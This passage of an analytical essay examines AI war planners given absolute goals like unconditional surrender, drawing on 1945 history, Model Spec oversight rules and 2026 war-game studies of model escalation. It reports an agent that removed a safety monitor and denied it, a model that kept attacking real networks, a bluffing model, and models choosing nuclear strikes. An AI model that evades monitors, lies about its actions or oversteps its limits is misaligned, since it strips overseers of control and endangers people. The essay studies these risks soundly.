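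Explicit threats were more credible than vague ones, and people were more willing to give in to them. Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence that automation added anything "somewhat inconsistent", though each of the three samples gave it some support. Compared with vague threats, automated ones also made the public see Russia as more dangerous, favour higher military spending and become less willing to disarm. The public thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, but the members of Parliament did not. Schwartz and Horowitz say firmly that states should not adopt such systems.

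Their results concern what people in Britain say they would do in an imagined crisis, and the threats were meant to keep countries out of a war. Getting an enemy to surrender, which is a public humiliation, is generally harder. A successful deterrent threat also never has to be carried out, whereas a planner with an absolute condition acts every month until the enemy gives in, and the side that made the commitment bears the burden throughout.

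### What can the enemy gain by surrendering?

In terms of the worked example, Schelling's argument is that commitment raises h. It can do so if enemy leaders are fighting on only because they expect a better offer, since they may give up once they are convinced that none will come. If h is 0.2 without a commitment, the planner would settle, at a cost of 40. If an irrevocable commitment raised h to 0.4, the cost of holding out would be only 25.

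Commitment can also lower h, because it removes the enemy's reasons to surrender. If h fell to 0.05, holding out would lead to losses of 200. Commitment might therefore reduce losses by 15 or increase them by 160, so a commander should be fairly confident about how the enemy will react before choosing an absolute condition.

The history gives some grounds for expecting the worse reaction. A planner that could offer nothing would not have given Suzuki the faint hope about the emperor that he used to argue for surrender. An enemy that can't earn better treatment also has less reason to spare prisoners or leave a port intact. Leaders who expect to hang have the least to gain from giving up, and they are often the people who would have to order the surrender.

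In a game of chicken, throwing away your steering wheel works when the other driver would lose only face by swerving. A government that expects surrender to be about as bad as defeat has little reason to give in. The tactic also ends in a crash if the other car has broken down in the road. Similarly, an enemy whose leaders are dead, or whose army has stopped obeying them, can't give in even to a credible threat.

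The closest real example of such a commitment left the final decision to a person. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which Schwartz and Horowitz describe. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link was down, the system treated the leadership as dead and passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. A link can fail for other reasons, so the designers had a recognition problem of their own, but the officer might notice if that had happened.

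### Remedies

A commander can tell the planner why the surrender matters. If the purpose is to stop Japan from attacking its neighbours again, an emperor who commands the army is a serious obstacle, but a ceremonial one is not. OpenAI takes a similar approach in the Model Spec, its public guidance for its models. It wrote the document for the models in ChatGPT and in outside developers' products, which are very different from war planners, but their instructions can also fail to cover a situation. When OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, it argued in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models must understand people's intentions so that they can use good judgment in such cases. Constantin (2026) summarises the idea in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, saying that the model should grasp what people want instead of following instructions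 word for word.

The new Spec also warns against going too far in interpreting instructions. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI criticizes both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides" what someone really wants. A planner might have concluded on 10 August that Truman didn't care much about the throne, and been more or less right. But choosing between Stimson's and Byrnes's advice was the president's job. Under this guidance, the planner should have explained what the Japanese message might mean and asked him to decide.

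Stating a purpose can also make the aim harder to satisfy. Roosevelt wanted to destroy a philosophy of conquest, and a planner told to do that might never find enough evidence that it had succeeded. The purpose therefore has to be something people can check, such as the enemy's disarmament.

Another remedy is a time limit on the planner's authority. The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) required the model and the user to agree on the scope of any task the model carried out on its own, including what it might do, which side effects were acceptable and when it had to pause for approval. Every scope also needed a shutdown timer, after which the model would stop until someone confirmed a new one. OpenAI's example is a business trip to London, with a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to make the bookings.

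A fixed review works well in the worked example because waiting helps show which enemy the planner is facing. An enemy with an h of 0.5 has a seven in eight chance of surrendering within three months, while one with an h of 0.1 has only about a one in four chance, so three months without a surrender is good evidence of the lower h. It is harder to decide what the planner should do if nobody turns up to the review. A travel agent can stop, but troops under fire can't, so a war planner would need a fallback, such as holding its positions and suspending air raids. An enemy that learns the review date may also hold out until then.

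A cost limit would protect against the worst cases. In the example, a limit of 60 allows six months of fighting. If h, the monthly chance of surrender, is 0.5, the war has less than a 2 percent chance of reaching the limit without a surrender. If h is 0.1, the chance is 53 percent. But a limit counts what the war has already cost, whereas a planner with a weighed goal compares only future costs. If h is still 0.5 after six unlucky months, the expected cost of holding out is another 20 and the cost of conceding the point is 40, so stopping at the limit would be a mistake. Rodin and Moellendorf's dispute about past deaths raises the same issue. The limit works better if reaching it triggers a review rather than a settlement.

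The effect of a limit on losses also depends on whose losses count. A planner that counts only its own side's casualties can stay within the limit by bombing cities instead of sending infantry. The October 2026 Spec, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), requires explicit and specific permission for side effects that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. But OpenAI also moved the rule on side effects from the top level, which no instruction can override, to a level that users can change. Mowshowitz regretted this, though he reported that, according to an AI model he consulted, the move made no practical difference. It could make a large difference for a war planner, because the user would be the commander who wanted the surrender.

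#### Leaving the last word to people

The new Spec puts human oversight at the top level. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model must accept that its judgment may be wrong even when it is confident, and must cooperate when authorized people want to correct, pause, replace or shut it down. It may object through proper channels but may not hide information or evade their supervision, directly or indirectly. A planner following this rule could not have an absolute termination condition, because the people in charge could always change the condition or call off the war.

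The best-known argument for keeping people in control comes from an incident on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be a computer error and did not pass it up the chain of command. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the case, but they also describe automation bias, people's tendency to trust computers too much. Another officer with this bias might have believed the warning.

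People who have the power to change an aim can also decline to use it, as Roosevelt did in early 1944 when his generals wanted him to restate the Casablanca demand. A scheduled review would at least have forced him to decide again. Somebody with the authority to stop must also remain. If only the president can end a planner's mission, and the enemy has killed him or cut communications with his office, the winner may have nobody who can accept a surrender.

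Written rules also work only as well as the model has been trained to follow them. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Constantin reports that a week before the new version came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A commander who depends on being able to interrupt a planner should therefore have a way to do so that doesn't rely on the planner's cooperation, such as control over who receives its orders.

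Human authority is the most important of these remedies because people can use it to correct a badly stated purpose or a foolish limit. But the evidence from 1944 suggests that it works poorly unless people have to use it by a set date.

### Where the comparison with 1945 breaks down

No Allied leader ever worked under an absolute termination condition. Roosevelt allowed exceptions, and Byrnes found wording that the Japanese could accept. The history is therefore evidence only of what happens when stubborn but flexible people make an extreme demand. A planner that could make no exceptions might do considerably worse, but we can't estimate how much worse from any past war.

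The Casablanca demand was also a public statement. Much of the harm that critics blame it for came through Goebbels, who could quote it, and much of its value came from reassuring Stalin and holding the alliance together. A setting inside a planner would have none of these effects unless people knew about it. A secret setting also could not frighten the enemy into surrendering, so it would have the drawbacks of an absolute condition without the credibility that is supposed to justify them.

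The worked example also treats h as steady from month to month, but two atomic bombs and a Soviet invasion transformed Japan's prospects between 6 and 9 August 1945. It also assumes that the winning side is certain of victory if it waits long enough. The Allies could reasonably expect victory by 1945, but a planner might be given the same termination condition in a war like the one with Iran, where the enemy can hold out indefinitely.

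The Allies' staffs never studied how demanding unconditional surrender would affect the war. An AI planner could produce such a study quickly and repeat it every week, if its instructions let it evaluate the aim as well as pursue it.

The planners in the example are also pure calculators, unlike the language models that armies might now use. Those models learned from human writing, in which "unconditional surrender" has had meanings ranging from Grant's in his note to Buckner to Trump's in describing a memorandum. A model ordered to obtain unconditional surrender might take the phrase literally or interpret it as generously as Truman did, and only experiments with such models can show which it would do.

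## Do current AI models settle or concede in simulated wars?

AI models rarely conceded anything or accepted a settlement in the war games researchers ran with them in 2026. The rules often gave them little reason to, so it is hard to tell how much of this behavior came from the models themselves. None of the researchers ordered a model to obtain an unconditional surrender.

### What military planning does AI do today?

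The AI strategy of the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Defense Department, included a project called Agent Network to develop AI agents for decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. They do not select or strike targets on their own, and commanders remain in charge of every decision. In June, Tucker (2026) reported in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* that concerns remained about the power and governance of such agents.

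Agent Network builds on technology from Palantir, whose software also underpins the military's Maven Smart System. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) attributes that user count to a Pentagon official. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

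Officially, AI drafts options and people choose among them. The software can still influence how a war ends, because if it never lists a settlement, a busy commander has to think of one on their own.

### Payne's nuclear crisis game

Two 2024 studies, by Rivera and colleagues and by Lamparth and colleagues, found that older language models tended to escalate in war games and could be more aggressive than human experts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models in a much longer game. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

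On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action, and then chose an action, which could be different. Both sides chose at the same time. They had 30 options, shown to them as descriptions without numbers. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint, through stopping military activity and proposing a ceasefire, to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their positions before the crisis. The other 21 ranged from diplomatic protests to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

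No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting positions, which was chosen 45 times, or about 7 percent of the time. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme action that a rule simulating accidents escalated to all-out nuclear war.

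Models that were ahead didn't settle either. Payne finds that they more often pressed forward than recognized when to stop. In one twelve-turn game, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11, with 5 needed for outright victory. It interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened nuclear strikes on cities and won.

### How much of this came from the rules?

Payne offers two explanations for the lack of concessions. Training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. His appendices suggest a third explanation, that conceding gained the models nothing.

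After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had chosen the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A model that made a concession therefore usually lost territory and got nothing in exchange. Its public statement could include anything, but the model could not make a withdrawal conditional on the other side also withdrawing. A side won if it gained a lead of 5 points, or if it held more territory when time ran out. Surrender ended the game. Fighting wore down both armies, but sparing lives earned no credit under the rules.

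The scenarios also gave the models reasons not to back down. In one, allies would defect at any sign of weakness. In another, the side with more territory after 15 turns would win all the disputed mining rights, and Payne wrote in the prompt that there was "no partial victory". In a third, he told each leader that defeat would mean prison or execution for the government and subjugation for its people, much as Goebbels described defeat to the Germans. A model's refusal to surrender after such a prompt is weak evidence of its general tendencies.

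The rules don't fully explain the lack of concessions, though. GPT-5.2 often held back even when it was losing, and it lost all four of its games without deadlines against the other models, so it was not simply playing for territory. A symbolic gesture would have given up hardly any more territory than returning to the starting positions, which the models did 45 times, so we might have expected a few such gestures in more than 650 choices. The lack of small concessions is therefore better evidence about the models than the lack of surrenders, although the warnings about looking weak may partly explain it. Payne's tournament had no human players, so we don't know whether people would have conceded more under the same rules.

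### Deadlines

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline beyond a distant limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about, although half of these games ended in an outright win well before the deadline. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the results were:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
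| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when games had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. It was behind on the last turn of the mining game, and it reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It made a limited nuclear strike and won.

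Payne admits that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the stories that came with them. In two of the four deadline scenarios, the models were told that their country's or government's survival was at stake, and that alone could have led to more nuclear strikes.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) isolated the effect of a deadline in a much simpler game. Two copies of a model repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. A model did best if it alone attacked, second best if neither did, third best if both did, and worst if only its opponent did. Every game lasted at most ten rounds, but the models knew this in only one of the two versions. Chupilkin ran 80 games of each version, using GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model. War broke out in 65 percent of the games when the models didn't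 know the limit and in all of them when they did.

Standard game theory predicts this. In round ten, the last round, nobody can punish an attack afterward, so attacking is the better choice. A player who expects an attack in round ten has no reason to hold back in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The models often made this argument explicitly.

In another version, the end point was unknown but the models could send each other public messages, and war broke out in only 42.5 percent of games. The messages seem to have made war less likely, even though a model could promise restraint and attack anyway.

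These results suggest that a planner whose authority expires on a fixed date might gamble just before that date. In both studies, however, the deadline ended the game for good, whereas a review can end with permission to continue. A planner facing a review should therefore have less reason to gamble, as long as it is not scored on what it has won by then.

### A game that rewards surrender

Ricci (2026), in *Age of LLM*, tested 15 models on a board game, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, all newer than the versions Payne tested. Each player tries to destroy the other's base with tanks or a nuclear bomb, and neither can see the whole map. A win is worth 3 points, a draw 1 and a defeat nothing. A player can also demand that the other surrender by a certain turn, and a player who accepts this ultimatum gets half a point instead of nothing.

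In 54 matches, the models accepted 3 of 59 ultimatums, 1 of 14 peace offers, and 3 of 46 proposals for a three-turn ceasefire.

Most of the refusals behind those rates may have been sensible, even if they look stubborn. If we ignore draws, a player with a one-in-six chance of winning can expect half a point from playing on, so it should accept an ultimatum only if its chances are worse than that. It should accept an offer of peace only if its chances are below one in three. Most players in an evenly matched game have better chances, and those who don't may not know it, because each side's stock of uranium is secret. In the 46 matches that ended with a nuclear strike, the loser had no warning of it. This is the problem Fearon described, in which two sides disagree about who is stronger. Refusing a ceasefire also made sense, because a ceasefire stopped conventional attacks but let the other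 side keep building its bomb.

Judging by the half-points in the final scores, the three models that surrendered were Kimi 2.6, Kimi K2.7 Code and Nemotron 3 Ultra, all among the weaker players. Training evidently does not prevent every model from surrendering when surrendering is to its advantage.

The one accepted peace offer came from the side that was ahead. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 24 of the 25 units of uranium it needed for a bomb, but it claimed to have 25 and offered a draw. GLM 5.2, which had 11, treated the threat as credible and accepted. DeepSeek took a certain 1 point instead of a probable 3, though it could not see how far behind GLM was. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a winning model settling for less than victory.

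This is only one match, and Ricci's opening instructions may have discouraged others like it. They named nuclear and military victory as the ways to win and mentioned peace only as a way to force a draw.

### Asking for a single decision

Other researchers ask a model for a single recommendation instead of having it play a war game. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. Half the scenarios concerned escalation in a crisis, and the rest concerned arms control or the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to every model five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

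In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening force, or using force, and the force could be conventional or nuclear. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Almost all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. Models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 percent when advising the United States.

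The answers also varied between runs, which a commander who asked only once would have no way of knowing. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Jensen and colleagues, like Payne, gave the models no option to negotiate terms. But they reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added, and asked any model that picked it for its own recommendation. In the arms control scenarios, where the original choice was to cooperate or not, models rejected both options in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. The sample is small, but it suggests that some of the models' apparent unwillingness to bargain in these studies comes from not being given the option.

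#### The language of the prompt

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether a model's advice depends on the language of the question. Nine models advised Alpha, a fictional country competing with its neighbour Beta for a resource. Touchent scripted nine rounds of rising tension, then asked each model for its move in the tenth and final round. Alpha had nuclear weapons and Beta had none, so a launch would destroy Beta and win the game with no risk of retaliation. In the prompt, Touchent told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics.

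Alpha was losing badly in one version, evenly matched in another and already certain to win in the third. Touchent ran each version 30 times in each of four languages. For four of the models, the table shows the percentage of runs in which each one launched, first in English and then in Japanese.

| Model | Alpha losing | Level | Alpha already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 / 43 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
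| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 / 90 | 93 / 17 | 40 / 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 53 / 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 97 |

The last column matters most for a planner that is winning a war. In that case, destroying Beta gained Alpha nothing except the removal of any remaining doubt, but GPT-5.2 still did it nearly every time. Three other models, from Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, did much the same. A planner that ranks victory above any losses or harm would behave this way, although Touchent had given the models none to weigh.

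Japanese prompts made the Claude models more restrained, and Gemini Pro too when Alpha was already winning. Other languages did not reliably have this effect, and Gemini Pro launched in every French and Portuguese run. The language the model reasoned in seems to have mattered more than the language of the prompt. Touchent gave Claude Sonnet the English prompt for the version in which Alpha was winning. It launched in 40 percent of runs with no instruction about reasoning, 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese, and 93 percent when told to reason in English.

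Three of these studies included GPT-5.2. It almost never recommended using nuclear weapons in Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, used them in Payne's game mainly when it faced a deadline, and used them nearly every time in Touchent's. The three designs differ in too many ways to say exactly why, but how the researchers set up the decision mattered at least as much as the choice of model.

### The experiment nobody ran

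None of these studies tests an AI planner ordered by a commander to obtain unconditional surrender. Payne's models could make concessions but had no settlement to accept. Ricci's models could demand surrender, but they chose when to do so and could offer peace instead. Touchent's models were ordered to win against an enemy that had no way to surrender. None of the researchers told a model to accept a reasonable settlement either, so we don't know how readily the same models would stop fighting if they were told to do so.

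A direct test would put a model on the winning side, order it to accept nothing but unconditional surrender, and then have the enemy offer a nearly unconditional surrender, as Japan did on 10 August 1945. The model should be able to accept, refuse, ask the enemy to clarify, or refer the offer to its commander. Researchers could then add the purpose of the demand or a limit on acceptable losses to the order, and see whether the model stopped fighting sooner. They would need many runs of each version, because Jensen and colleagues' models often changed their answers.

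They should also include clear signs that the war is already over. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking a network that testers had told it was simulated, despite considerable evidence that the systems it was breaking into were real. In later reruns it stopped only when researchers made that evidence unambiguous, and a message like Japan's offer of 10 August is far from clear.
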